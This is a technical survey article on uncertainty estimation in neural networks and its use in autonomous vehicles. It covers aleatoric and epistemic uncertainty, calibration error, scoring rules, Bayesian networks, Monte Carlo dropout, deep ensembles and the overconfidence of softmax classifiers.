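# Uncertainty estimation in neural networks and its use in autonomous systems

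## What it means for a network to know when it may be wrong

Uncertainty estimation is the part of machine learning that studies how far a user can trust any single output of a model. Most of the work deals with neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train a network by setting its weights to fit examples with known answers. The trained network then turns a new input, such as a camera image, into an output, which may be a category such as pedestrian or lorry (classification) or a quantity such as a distance (regression). An ordinary network gives no reliable sign of how likely that output is to be wrong, which matters because cars, drones and robots act on such outputs, often before anyone has checked them.

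A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) needs about 40 metres to stop with firm braking. If its network estimates that an object ahead is 50 metres away, the car seems to have ten metres to spare and could hold its speed a moment longer. Whether it should depends on how far off the estimate is likely to be, which the estimate alone doesn't show. Suppose the network's errors on images like this one follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. If the standard deviation of those errors, roughly their typical size, is 2 metres, the chance that the object is nearer than 40 metres is about 3 in 10 million. If it is 10 metres, the same estimate leaves a 16% chance, and the car should already be braking.

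Saying that a network "knows" it may be wrong is shorthand for saying that it produces, along with each prediction, a second output that tracks the chance or size of an error. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) contrast ordinary models, which return a single answer such as "50 metres" or "pedestrian", with models that return a distribution, given as a mean and standard deviation or as a probability for every class. It is easy to make a network produce a second number but hard to make that number trustworthy, partly because it can be trustworthy in several different senses.

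### Noise and ignorance

Researchers usually classify uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may assign a probability of one half to each answer in both cases, but they can look up only the meaning of the word.

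The coin is a case of *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more training examples of the same kind would not remove. On the road, a pedestrian 80 metres away at dusk covers a few grainy pixels, and a range of distances fits those pixels about equally well. Laser scanners have a similar problem because, as Valdenegro-Toro notes, their measurement error usually grows with distance. The word *kichwa* is a case of *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more or better data could reduce. A lorry lying on its side across the lane in daylight can make a sharp image, but if the training set held no overturned lorries, the network's estimate of the lorry's distance is still partly a guess.

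Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, measured epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They trained networks to estimate depth from single photographs, using a quarter, a half and then all of a set of 400 training images with depths measured by a laser scanner. The epistemic variance, which they calculated from the spread of repeated randomised runs, fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78 as the data grew, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the fully trained network on a different collection of images, showing indoor rooms, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 but the aleatoric variance did not rise, so a system that monitored only aleatoric variance would not have detected that the images were unusual.

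The paper's other experiment gave less clear results. A network trained to label the parts of road scenes had almost nine times as much epistemic uncertainty on indoor rooms as on road scenes, but its aleatoric uncertainty also more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary, which states that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on inputs unlike the training data. Training on four times as many road images also didn't lower the epistemic uncertainty on rooms, which was 0.0109 with a quarter of the road data and 0.0118 with all of it.

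More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. Somebody tosses a hidden coin once. All the training data come from place A, where every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden one. The network must predict labels at place B, where the label always equals the hidden coin. The uncertainty at B is wholly epistemic by the field's standard measure, because anyone who knew the hidden coin would have none. One example from B would remove that uncertainty, but a million examples from A would not reduce it at all. If a small share of the training data does come from B, the uncertainty eventually falls, but the number of examples required is inversely proportional to that share. Similarly, if overturned lorries appear in one frame out of ten million, a carmaker would reduce its network's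 uncertainty about them very little by collecting another million frames of ordinary driving, but might reduce it a good deal by staging a few overturned lorries on a test track. The definition above includes "more or better data" because it matters which data the engineers collect.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the equipment. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability may count as either kind depending on the type of model and the inputs it receives. For a network that receives only camera images, the ambiguity in the few pixels showing the pedestrian at dusk is irreducible noise, but adding a radar makes much of it resolvable. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both uncertainties together, describes this more generally as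 adding features to the input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that adding inputs reduces aleatoric uncertainty but increases epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit and needs more data.

Some researchers doubt that two categories are enough. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that people use the two terms for more than two distinct quantities, and that this causes much of the confusion in the literature. The criticism seems fair, but the distinction is still useful in practice. The source of the uncertainty matters when a car has time to do something else before deciding whether to brake, though only the total matters if it must decide immediately. Slowing down helps with a distant blur because the next frames will be clearer. It helps much less with the overturned lorry, which the network would still misjudge at closer range. In that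 case, the useful responses are to pass the decision on and to save the images for the next round of training.

### Whether the stated chances come true

The most familiar test of an uncertainty estimate is *calibration*, which is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. If a network is well calibrated, about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Calibration can only be tested over many predictions, because a single wrong prediction made with 90% confidence does not show that the network is poorly calibrated.

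To put a number on the disagreement, a tester sorts the predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) used as its main measure the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which averages these gaps and weights each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

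Here n(b) is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a network names the objects in 1,000 images. It gives 95% confidence to 600 of its answers, of which 540 are right, and 70% confidence to the other 400, of which 280 are right. The 600 answers are 90% accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05. The other 400 are 70% accurate, so they have no gap. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

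The average calibration error of 0.03 somewhat understates the problem in the cases that looked safest. Of the 600 answers given at 95% confidence, 60 were wrong rather than 30, so a driver who relied on the stated confidence would meet errors twice as often as expected. For risk-averse uses, Valdenegro-Toro recommends also looking at the *maximum* calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.05.

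The choice of bins can also hide miscalibration. If 300 of the 400 less confident answers in the example were right instead (75%), the network would be overconfident by 0.05 in the more confident group and underconfident by 0.05 in the other, giving an ECE of 0.05. Putting all 1,000 predictions into one bin would give an ECE of only 0.01, because the average confidence is 85% and the accuracy is 84%. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) criticizes the original definition for leaving the binning ambiguous, and Valdenegro-Toro concedes that no number of bins is best. Differences of about 0.01 between published figures may therefore mean very little.

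For a distance there is no "right" or "wrong" answer to count, and testers use intervals instead. A well-calibrated network's 90% intervals contain the true distance nine times in ten, its 50% intervals half the time, and so on. (Conformal prediction, a more recent family of techniques, can guarantee such coverage on average under certain conditions.)

However, a network can be perfectly calibrated and still report useless confidences. In the original example, 820 of the 1,000 answers were right. If the network reported 82% confidence for every image, the ECE would drop from 0.03 to zero, but its confidence would no longer separate the 600 answers with a 10% error rate from the 400 with a 30% error rate. Similarly, a network that estimates distances could achieve calibration by ignoring the picture and always returning the spread of distances in the whole dataset. Valdenegro-Toro calls such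 cases ways to cheat calibration.

### Scoring a forecast, and declining to make one

A better score would penalize the constant 82%. The usual choice is the *negative log-likelihood*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. An answer given with 95% confidence receives a penalty of 0.05 if it is right but 3.0 if it is wrong, because the network had left only 5% for that outcome.

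The scores below are averages over the 1,000 answers, with "right" and "wrong" as the two outcomes. The middle row shows what the scores would be if the 95% were corrected to the true 90%.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Error rate if the network answers only its 600 most confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 70% | 0.03 | 0.452 | 10% |
| 90% and 70% | 0 | 0.439 | 10% |
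| 82% for everything | 0 | 0.471 | 18% |

The constant forecast beats the original network on ECE but comes last on negative log-likelihood. The rankings differ because negative log-likelihood is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that only a forecast matching the true probabilities achieves the best expected score. Accuracy is not a proper scoring rule because it depends only on which class is ranked highest.

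For a distance, with a predicted mean μ, a predicted standard deviation σ and a true value y, the Gaussian version of the score is

½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term measures the error relative to the predicted spread, σ. The first term grows with σ, so a network cannot get a low score by predicting an enormous σ everywhere. If the network estimates that an object is 50 metres away and it is actually 44 metres away, the score is 6.1 with σ = 2, 4.3 with σ = 30, and 3.2 with σ = 6. The score of 3.2 is the lowest possible for this error, because σ matches the error's actual size.

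Engineers can also train the network on this formula. It then learns the aleatoric part of the spread without anyone labelling the images with their uncertainty. *Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) describes such a network as oblivious to its epistemic uncertainty, and presents an MIT method meant to fill this gap. The gap arises because the formula shapes σ only where there are training examples. For something absent from them, such as an overturned lorry, the network returns whatever σ its weights happen to give.

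The last column of the table is for a different kind of test, *selective prediction*, which lets a network decline cases in which its confidence is low. Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace the idea of a classifier with a reject option to 1970. The tester ranks all cases by confidence, lets the network answer only those with the highest confidence, and plots the error rate against the share answered. For the network with confidences of 95% and 70%, the error rate is 10% when it answers 600 cases, 15% when it answers 800 and 18% when it answers them all. For the network whose confidence is always 82%, the curve is flat at 18% because its confidence can't be used to rank the cases.

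This curve depends only on the order of the cases by confidence, so it stays the same if 95% is corrected to 90%, or even if every confidence is halved. Kendall and Gal drew similar curves for their networks, removing the most uncertain pixels first, and found that the aleatoric and epistemic measures, each used alone, gave nearly the same result. So on familiar images, either measure may be enough to identify the risky cases.

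*Deferral* means handing a decision to a person or a backup system, or making a safe stop, when the network does not give an answer. A program that sorts photographs can set the hard ones aside for later, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second keeps moving while the decision is pending, and stopping has its own drawbacks.

### The price of a wrong probability

Suppose a stop causes 1 unit of harm, through delay and annoyance to the traffic behind, a collision causes 1,000, and stopping always prevents the collision. If the probability of a collision when the car drives on is p, driving on causes 1,000 × p units of harm on average and stopping causes 1. The two are equal at p = 0.001, so the car should stop whenever the probability exceeds 0.1%.

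Now suppose the network outputs 0.05% when the true probability is 0.5%. Based on the network's output, the expected loss from driving on is 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from stopping, so the car drives on. The true expected loss from driving on is 5.

Overestimating the risk is a less serious mistake. If a network outputs 0.5% when the true probability is 0.05%, the car stops, taking a loss of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. The net loss is 0.5, compared with 4 for the opposite mistake. Unnecessary stops are also easy to notice, and passengers will soon stop using a car that makes them at every junction.

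Errors like these would barely affect the average calibration error. Even if the network estimated the collision probability at 0.05% in every case when it was really 0.5%, this would add only 0.0045 to the ECE, less than a sixth of the object-naming network's score above. Testing for the error directly is also slow, because in 200 situations with a true collision probability of 0.5%, there is a better than one-in-three chance of seeing no collisions.

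Small errors in σ do the same kind of damage. With the object at an estimated 50 metres and a predicted standard deviation of 2 metres, the chance that it is nearer than 40 metres was 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is really 4 metres, the chance is 0.6%, six times the threshold for stopping. Underestimating the standard deviation by a factor of two therefore makes the network underestimate the chance of a rare, potentially fatal error by a factor of about 20,000. The calculation also assumes that errors are Gaussian, and real errors may well have fatter tails.

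### Inputs from outside the training data

All the measures so far compare a network's outputs with the truth on a set of test cases, usually one that resembles the training data. But road conditions do not stay the same as in the training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use, and Valdenegro-Toro separates three forms of it. The inputs may change, as when a network trained in summer is used in snow. The proportions of the labels may change, as when far more of the objects ahead are children near a school at three o'clock. Or the meaning of a label may change, as when a road marking means something different in another country.

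An *out-of-distribution input* is an input of a kind absent from the training data, such as an outdoor road shown to a network that has seen only indoor rooms. Detectors tend to identify such obvious cases easily. Inputs that resemble the training data are harder to detect. For example, a network that has never seen a horse-drawn cart may confidently classify it as another wheeled vehicle that it looks like.

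A detector for unfamiliar inputs assigns each input a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The network's own uncertainty is not a reliable score, although it is an obvious candidate. When Valdenegro-Toro showed pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits, its uncertainty was very low for some of the clothing and high for some ordinary digits.

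There may also be a limit in principle to how well uncertainty can be estimated. Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider someone estimating the bias of a coin from a series of tosses. The uncertainty of the estimate is easy to work out if the coin stays the same, but if somebody might swap it at any moment, it is hard to say how uncertain one should be, let alone reduce that uncertainty.

A useful uncertainty estimate therefore has to meet three demands: its probabilities should match the frequencies of events, it should rank risky cases above safe ones, and it should flag unfamiliar inputs. Meeting one demand is poor evidence of meeting another. A network that is right 82% of the time and always reports 82% confidence matches the frequencies perfectly but can't rank cases by risk. Halving all of a network's confidences preserves its ranking, but the probabilities may no longer match the frequencies.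 A network could meet both demands on dry summer roads and still give 95% confidence to its classification of a snowdrift, and no test on summer data would reveal this. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibration on familiar data is a weak predictor of behaviour under distribution shift. Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs, such as snowdrifts and overturned lorries, would not help with the pedestrian at dusk, who is familiar but hard to see.

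## Bayesian networks, dropout sampling and ensembles, 1992 to 2017

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the same training images about equally well, and ordinary training keeps just one of them. This matters only when the discarded settings would have given very different distances for a new image, because the single answer then does not show how little the training data constrained it. Most early work on epistemic uncertainty tried to estimate this disagreement.

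### A distribution over weights

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used Bayesian statistics to put error bars on a network's weights and on its output. The Bayesian approach starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive, such as a Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each setting w by the probability that w gives to the training data D. After rescaling so that everything adds up to one, the result is the *posterior*, p(w | D), which is high for settings that were plausible beforehand and also fit the data. A *Bayesian neural network* predicts by averaging over all possible settings in proportion to their posterior probability:

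p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the new image and y the distance. If there were only three possible settings, the integral would be a sum of three terms. Suppose the settings have posterior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and give distances of 50, 48 and 40 metres. The weighted average distance is 47.4 metres, and the weighted standard deviation is 3.8 metres. Ordinary training would keep only the most probable setting, so the network would predict 50 metres.

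Real networks have far too many settings for this. In *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, Neal used a tiny network that predicts where a two-jointed robot arm ends up. It had 16 hidden units and 82 weights, so trying ten values of each weight would take 10⁸² evaluations. Networks for camera images have millions of weights. No formula can replace these evaluations, because the output depends on the weights in a nonlinear way. Even the posterior probability of a single setting can't be calculated, since the rescaling needs a sum over all the settings. A program can only calculate how much more probable one setting is than another.

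Choosing the prior is also difficult. In his 1995 thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal points out that a prior over weights has no obvious relation to what people know about the problem. An engineer may know that distances change smoothly as an object approaches, but not what that implies for any particular weight. Neal designed priors that remain reasonable as the network grows without limit. In that limit, some of them become Gaussian processes, a standard statistical model that assigns probabilities directly to functions, which makes assumptions such as smoothness easier to state.

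### Approximating the posterior

The *Laplace approximation* replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The engineer trains the network as usual to find the most probable weights, then measures how sharply the posterior falls away from them in each direction. The steeper the fall, the more narrowly the data constrain the weights. The table of these curvatures has n² entries for n weights, which is 6,724 for Neal's small network and a trillion for a network with a million weights. Modern versions therefore simplify the table or cover only the network's last layer. A Gaussian also describes only one peak, but the posterior of a large network has many.

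*Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, which Neal called hybrid Monte Carlo, assumes no particular shape for the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape where the probable settings lie in the valleys. The program gives the particle a random push and simulates its frictionless motion in small steps, using the same gradients as ordinary training. An exact simulation would keep the particle's total energy constant, but the steps introduce small errors. If the energy has fallen by the end of the run, the program accepts the new position. If it has risen by ΔH, the program accepts with probability exp(−ΔH), which is 90% for a rise of 0.1 and 5% for a rise of 3, and otherwise counts the old position again. This rule exactly corrects the bias from the errors, so after an initial period the recorded positions are draws from the true posterior. Averaging over the networks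 with those weights then approximates the integral.

For the robot arm, Neal ran 500 trajectories of 1,000 steps each and discarded the networks from the first 250. The averaged predictions of the remaining 250 networks had a squared error of 0.00559 on new cases, slightly better than any result from conventional training, and the networks disagreed more on inputs outside the region covered by the training data. The run took about four hours and required 500,000 passes through a training set of only 200 examples. In *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method*, Neal argues that the technique can get arbitrarily close to the true predictive distribution, which a Gaussian approximation cannot. Researchers still use it mainly for that reason. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, large runs from 2021 serve as a reference for checking approximations that need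 less computation, which often differ substantially from the reference.

*Variational inference* turns the integral into an optimization problem. The engineer picks a simple family of distributions q(w), typically an independent Gaussian for every weight, and searches for the member closest to the posterior by minimizing

−E_q[log p(D | w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term is low when weights drawn from q fit the training data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from the prior, and including it keeps the two close. Ordinary gradient descent can minimize the sum, but each weight requires two numbers (a mean and a spread) instead of one. To make a prediction, the program draws several sets of weights from q and averages the resulting outputs.

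However, q usually has a single peak. Suppose the posterior has two equally good clusters of weights, one predicting that an object is 18 metres away and the other 22. The objective heavily penalizes any q that places probability in the gap between them, so q fits only one cluster and the uncertainty estimate leaves out the four-metre disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg offer this as an explanation for why variational networks have done worse than ensembles in benchmarks.

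### A network that predicts its own noise

In 1994 Nix and Weigend tried something much simpler, which was to give the network an extra output. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, later built on this design. The last layer returns a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), with a function that keeps the variance positive, and training minimizes

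½ log σ²(x) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

which is the Gaussian score from the previous section without its constant. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, call the technique mean-variance estimation.

Over many similar images, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error of the predictions, so the network learns how noisy each kind of image is. Dividing by σ² also reduces the influence of noisy examples on training. An error of 4 metres gives a loss of 8 if the network predicted a variance of 1, but only 1.9 if it predicted 16. Kendall and Gal call this learned attenuation and note that it makes training more robust to wrong labels. It could presumably also cause a network to stop improving on examples that are difficult but learnable.

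The variance captures only aleatoric uncertainty because training still ends with one setting of the weights, and the loss doesn't measure how many other settings would have fitted equally well. The target for σ² is the average squared error on a given kind of image, whether the training set holds a hundred such images or a hundred thousand.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted networks to 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. A single network that predicted both a mean and a variance gave a reasonable uncertainty band around the points, but averaging five such networks improved the band further out, where there was no data. They also tried a common shortcut, training five networks on squared error alone and using the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty, but this did worse than learning the variance.

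### Monte Carlo dropout

*Dropout* is a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units for each example, so that no unit depends too heavily on the others. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The program runs the same image through the network T times, with a different random selection of units switched off each time. The average of the T answers is the prediction, and their variance is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Adding a constant, 1/τ, for the noise in the data gives the total uncertainty.

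Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting a column of a weight matrix to zero, so a network with dropout defines a probability distribution over weights, in which each column is either at its learned value or at zero. Gal and Ghahramani treat this as the approximating distribution q in variational inference. They show that the usual training objective, with its penalty on large weights, approximately minimizes the divergence between q and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several Gaussian processes. The noise constant follows from the training settings as τ = pl²/(2Nλ), where p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is a length-scale from the prior, N is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the weight penalty.

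Dropout sampling was attractive because it worked on networks people already had. On each of ten small regression problems, it gave a better log-likelihood than an established form of variational inference and a rival method called probabilistic backpropagation. For Boston house prices, dropout scored −2.46, variational inference −2.90 and probabilistic backpropagation −2.57 (higher is better).

In a second test, Gal and Ghahramani rotated an image of a 1 in twelve stages and ran each image 100 times through a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the rest 7. For the two labelled 5, the probabilities from the 100 runs were scattered across almost the whole range from zero to one, so a single run could have returned 5 with high confidence.

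In a third test, the networks had to extend a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide beyond the training period, and all of them predicted badly. The uncertainty kept growing with distance from the training data in networks with ReLU units but levelled off in those with tanh units. Two engineers could therefore apply the same method to the same data and get quite different uncertainty estimates for inputs far from it. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the dropout rate sets both the strength of the regularization and the size of the uncertainty, so tuning it for accuracy also changes the error bars.

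### Deep ensembles

A *deep ensemble* gets its disagreement from networks that really are separate. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, then at DeepMind, gave this recipe:

1. Build several copies of a network, five by default, each with a mean and a variance as outputs.
2. Give every copy different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy on its own, on the whole training set in a different random order, with the mean-variance loss.
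4. Optionally, add slightly altered training examples, changed in the direction that raises the loss most.
5. For a new input, run all the copies and combine their answers.

The older practice in statistics was to train each ensemble member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In these experiments, resampling made the results worse, and random starting weights and shuffling made the members different enough without it.

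Suppose five members put an object at 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 metres, each with a variance of 4. The combined estimate is the mean, 20 metres, and the total variance is

(1/M) Σ σ²(m) + (1/M) Σ (μ(m) − 20)²

with M = 5 members. The first term averages the members' own variances and gives the aleatoric part, 4. The second measures how far their answers lie from the mean and gives the epistemic part, (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. The total is 6, a standard deviation of about 2.4 metres.

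The extra 2 can change a decision. A car at 41 kilometres per hour needs about 13 metres to stop with firm braking. The middle member on its own, with an estimate of 20 metres and a variance of 4, leaves a 0.02% chance that the object is nearer than that, which is below the 0.1% threshold for stopping in the previous section. With a variance of 6 the chance is 0.21%, and the car should brake. (Averaging the five bell curves, instead of replacing them with a single one, gives 0.16% and the same decision.)

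Five ensemble members give only a rough estimate of epistemic variance. If their predictions have a variance of 2 and were random draws from a Gaussian, the Gaussian's true variance could plausibly be anything from about 0.9 to 21. The estimate is better than none, but a planner shouldn't treat it as precise.

The ensemble had a better negative log-likelihood than Monte Carlo dropout on eight of the same ten regression problems, sometimes by a wide margin (1.38 against 1.99 on a building energy-efficiency dataset). But dropout had a smaller typical error on eight of the ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained their networks to optimize likelihood rather than squared error. Many of the differences are small, and the comparison is harder to interpret because it uses error bars for dropout that Gal and Ghahramani later corrected for being 4.5 times too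 wide.

The evidence favours the ensemble more clearly on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained both methods on handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures of letters. Dropout confidently labelled some letters as digits, while the ensemble's uncertainty rose much faster as it gained members. The ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. An ensemble can't flag an unfamiliar object if all its members mistake it for the same familiar one.

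Adding networks to an ensemble helps, but with diminishing returns. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, going from one network to five cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, while going from five to ten cut it only to 18.7%.

### Noise and ignorance in one network

Kendall and Gal combined the mean-variance network with Monte Carlo dropout in 2017. Their network predicts a mean and the logarithm of a variance for every pixel, and dropout stays on during prediction. Using the logarithm avoids division by zero during training. They ran each image through the network 50 times, then took the average of the 50 predicted variances as the aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the 50 means as the epistemic uncertainty. This is the same calculation as for the five ensemble members, with dropout runs in their place.

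The resulting uncertainty maps look sensible. Aleatoric uncertainty was high for distant pixels, reflective surfaces and the edges of objects, and epistemic uncertainty was high for things rare in the training images, such as people in one set of indoor scenes. The gains in accuracy were modest. In road-scene labelling, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 67.1% to 67.5%. For depth in outdoor photographs, the combined network lowered the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, almost entirely because of the aleatoric part, but it had the worst root-mean-square error of the four versions tested (4.08, against 3.92 for the plain network). Kendall and Gal present the combination as an improvement in accuracy, but of these two depth measures, only relative error improved.

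The larger problem was speed. Gal and Ghahramani had argued that the repeated runs could be done in parallel, taking no extra time. Kendall and Gal found that limited memory on the graphics card often prevented this, making 50 runs about 50 times slower than one. Their network needed 150 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 20 metres per second covers 3 metres. With 50 runs, the car would cover about 150 metres before the estimate arrived. The aleatoric output adds almost no computing time, but the epistemic part is needed to detect unfamiliar situations. Kendall and Gal left a real-time version of it for future research.

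### Are dropout and ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. They argued that a posterior has to depend on the data, but engineers often fix the dropout rate in advance, so it stays the same however much training data there is. They found it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share weights. Kendall and Gal's results weaken the objection somewhat. They kept the dropout rate at 0.2, and the epistemic variance of their depth network still fell by almost two thirds when they quadrupled the training data, because the learned weights changed. The variance therefore depends on the data, though this doesn't establish that its size is right.

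The same researchers called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true and represents uncertainty about which one, so with enough data the average narrows to a single candidate. An ensemble always weights its members equally, which may be an advantage when none of them is true.

Other researchers have since interpreted ensembles as Bayesian. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that networks with different starting weights end up at different peaks of the posterior, whereas variational inference and dropout cover the area around one peak. Five networks give a crude approximation of the integral over the posterior, but they may capture more of the disagreement that matters than hundreds of samples around one peak. In 2020, Pearce and colleagues also changed the training so that each network stays close to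 its own random draw from the prior. This brings the ensemble closer to true Bayesian inference, although the match is exact only under restrictive conditions.

Whether a method is Bayesian does not alone determine how reliable its uncertainty estimates are. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out that even exact Bayesian averaging may not handle distribution shift, and that a prior chosen for convenience can produce unreasonable uncertainties. An ordinary ensemble has no explicit prior, but its members' behavior far from the training data still depends on their design and starting weights. Both kinds of estimate need to be tested on inputs like those the system will encounter.

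### The cost, and ensembles that share weights

The methods place their costs in different parts of the system:

| Method | Training | Weights to store | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance network | One run | One set | 1 |
| Variational inference | One slower run | A mean and a spread for each weight | One per sample |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One very long run | One set per sample (250 in Neal's test) | One per sample |
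| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | One set | 50 for Kendall and Gal |
| Deep ensemble | Five runs | Five sets | 5 |

A company can train an ensemble of five networks overnight on rented machines, but a car has to store and run all five on board. It can run them at the same time if it has enough processors. A drone with one small chip may not have room for more than one.

Despite the computation they require, full ensembles remain the "de facto gold standard", according to a 2026 review by Gillis and Trappenberg. They rate ensembles above approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration, detection of unfamiliar inputs and performance under distribution shift. They caution that the lead narrows when each member is properly calibrated first, that part of it comes from comparing five networks' worth of training with one, and that their own ratings are rough placements drawn from studies with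 different networks and data.

Most attempts to reduce the cost let the members share weights. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) keeps one full weight matrix W and gives each member m two short vectors, r and s, which rescale its entries:

W(m) = W ⊙ (r(m) s(m)ᵀ)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, five separate members need 5 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.01 million. Sub-ensembles share the early layers and duplicate only the later ones. Masksembles uses a fixed set of overlapping dropout patterns in place of random ones. Snapshot ensembles save training time instead. They raise and lower the size of the training steps in cycles and keep a copy of the network from each cycle, but every copy still has to run on every image.

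Sharing tends to remove the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. If the true distance in the five-member example is 21 metres, the members' squared errors are 9, 4, 1, 0 and 1, which average 3, while the squared error of their combined estimate is 1. The difference of 2 equals the epistemic variance, as it would for any true distance. If sharing made all five members estimate 20 metres, the epistemic variance would be zero and averaging would not improve accuracy.

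Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 study by Zamyatin and colleagues that found the members of a BatchEnsemble computed almost identical functions and were poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Each member's small vectors had little influence compared with the weights that all the members shared. Snapshots from a single training run usually stay near one peak of the posterior, as does SWAG, a 2019 method that fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in training. Wilson and Izmailov closed much of the gap between SWAG and full ensembles by fitting such Gaussians around several independently trained networks, but this again required training all of those networks.

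## Overconfident networks and attempts to correct them, 2015 to 2019

Ensembles and dropout sampling need several runs for each image. An ordinary classifier returns a probability for its top answer after one run, and engineers commonly treated this probability as the network's confidence. Researchers then found that it was often far too high and looked for ways to correct it with little extra computation.

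### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number. The *softmax* function turns the scores z into probabilities that add up to one:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

If a network scores an image 4 for lorry, 1 for bus and 0 for car, the exponentials of those scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the network's confidence in "lorry" is about 94%.

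There were good reasons to read a classifier's output as confidence. Engineers train classifiers to minimize the negative log-likelihood, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Experiments also seemed to support this reading. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems.

But the theoretical argument covers only inputs like the training data. Softmax also compares the classes only with one another. Scores of −96, −99 and −100 give the same 94% for lorry as scores of 4, 1 and 0, because the differences between the scores are the same. If the image shows a horse-drawn cart, the three probabilities still add up to 100%, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these".

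### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved images that people could not recognize but that networks classified with near certainty. For each class, their program kept the image that had received the highest confidence so far. It repeatedly altered one of these images at random and kept the new version for any class in which it received a higher confidence than the current image. Some runs started from random noise and altered individual pixels. Others used a small pattern generator that tends to produce symmetry and repetition.

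The pixel version needed fewer than 50 generations to find unrecognizable images that a handwritten-digit network classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was only 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%. The pattern generator reached a median of 88% on the ImageNet network after 5,000 generations, similar to the network's confidence on real photographs.

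The patterned images often contained some feature of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for a baseball. A network trained to tell classes apart can rely on such a feature if no other class has it. A second network with different starting weights, or even a different design, also gave some of the images 99.99% confidence, so an ensemble might not flag them either.

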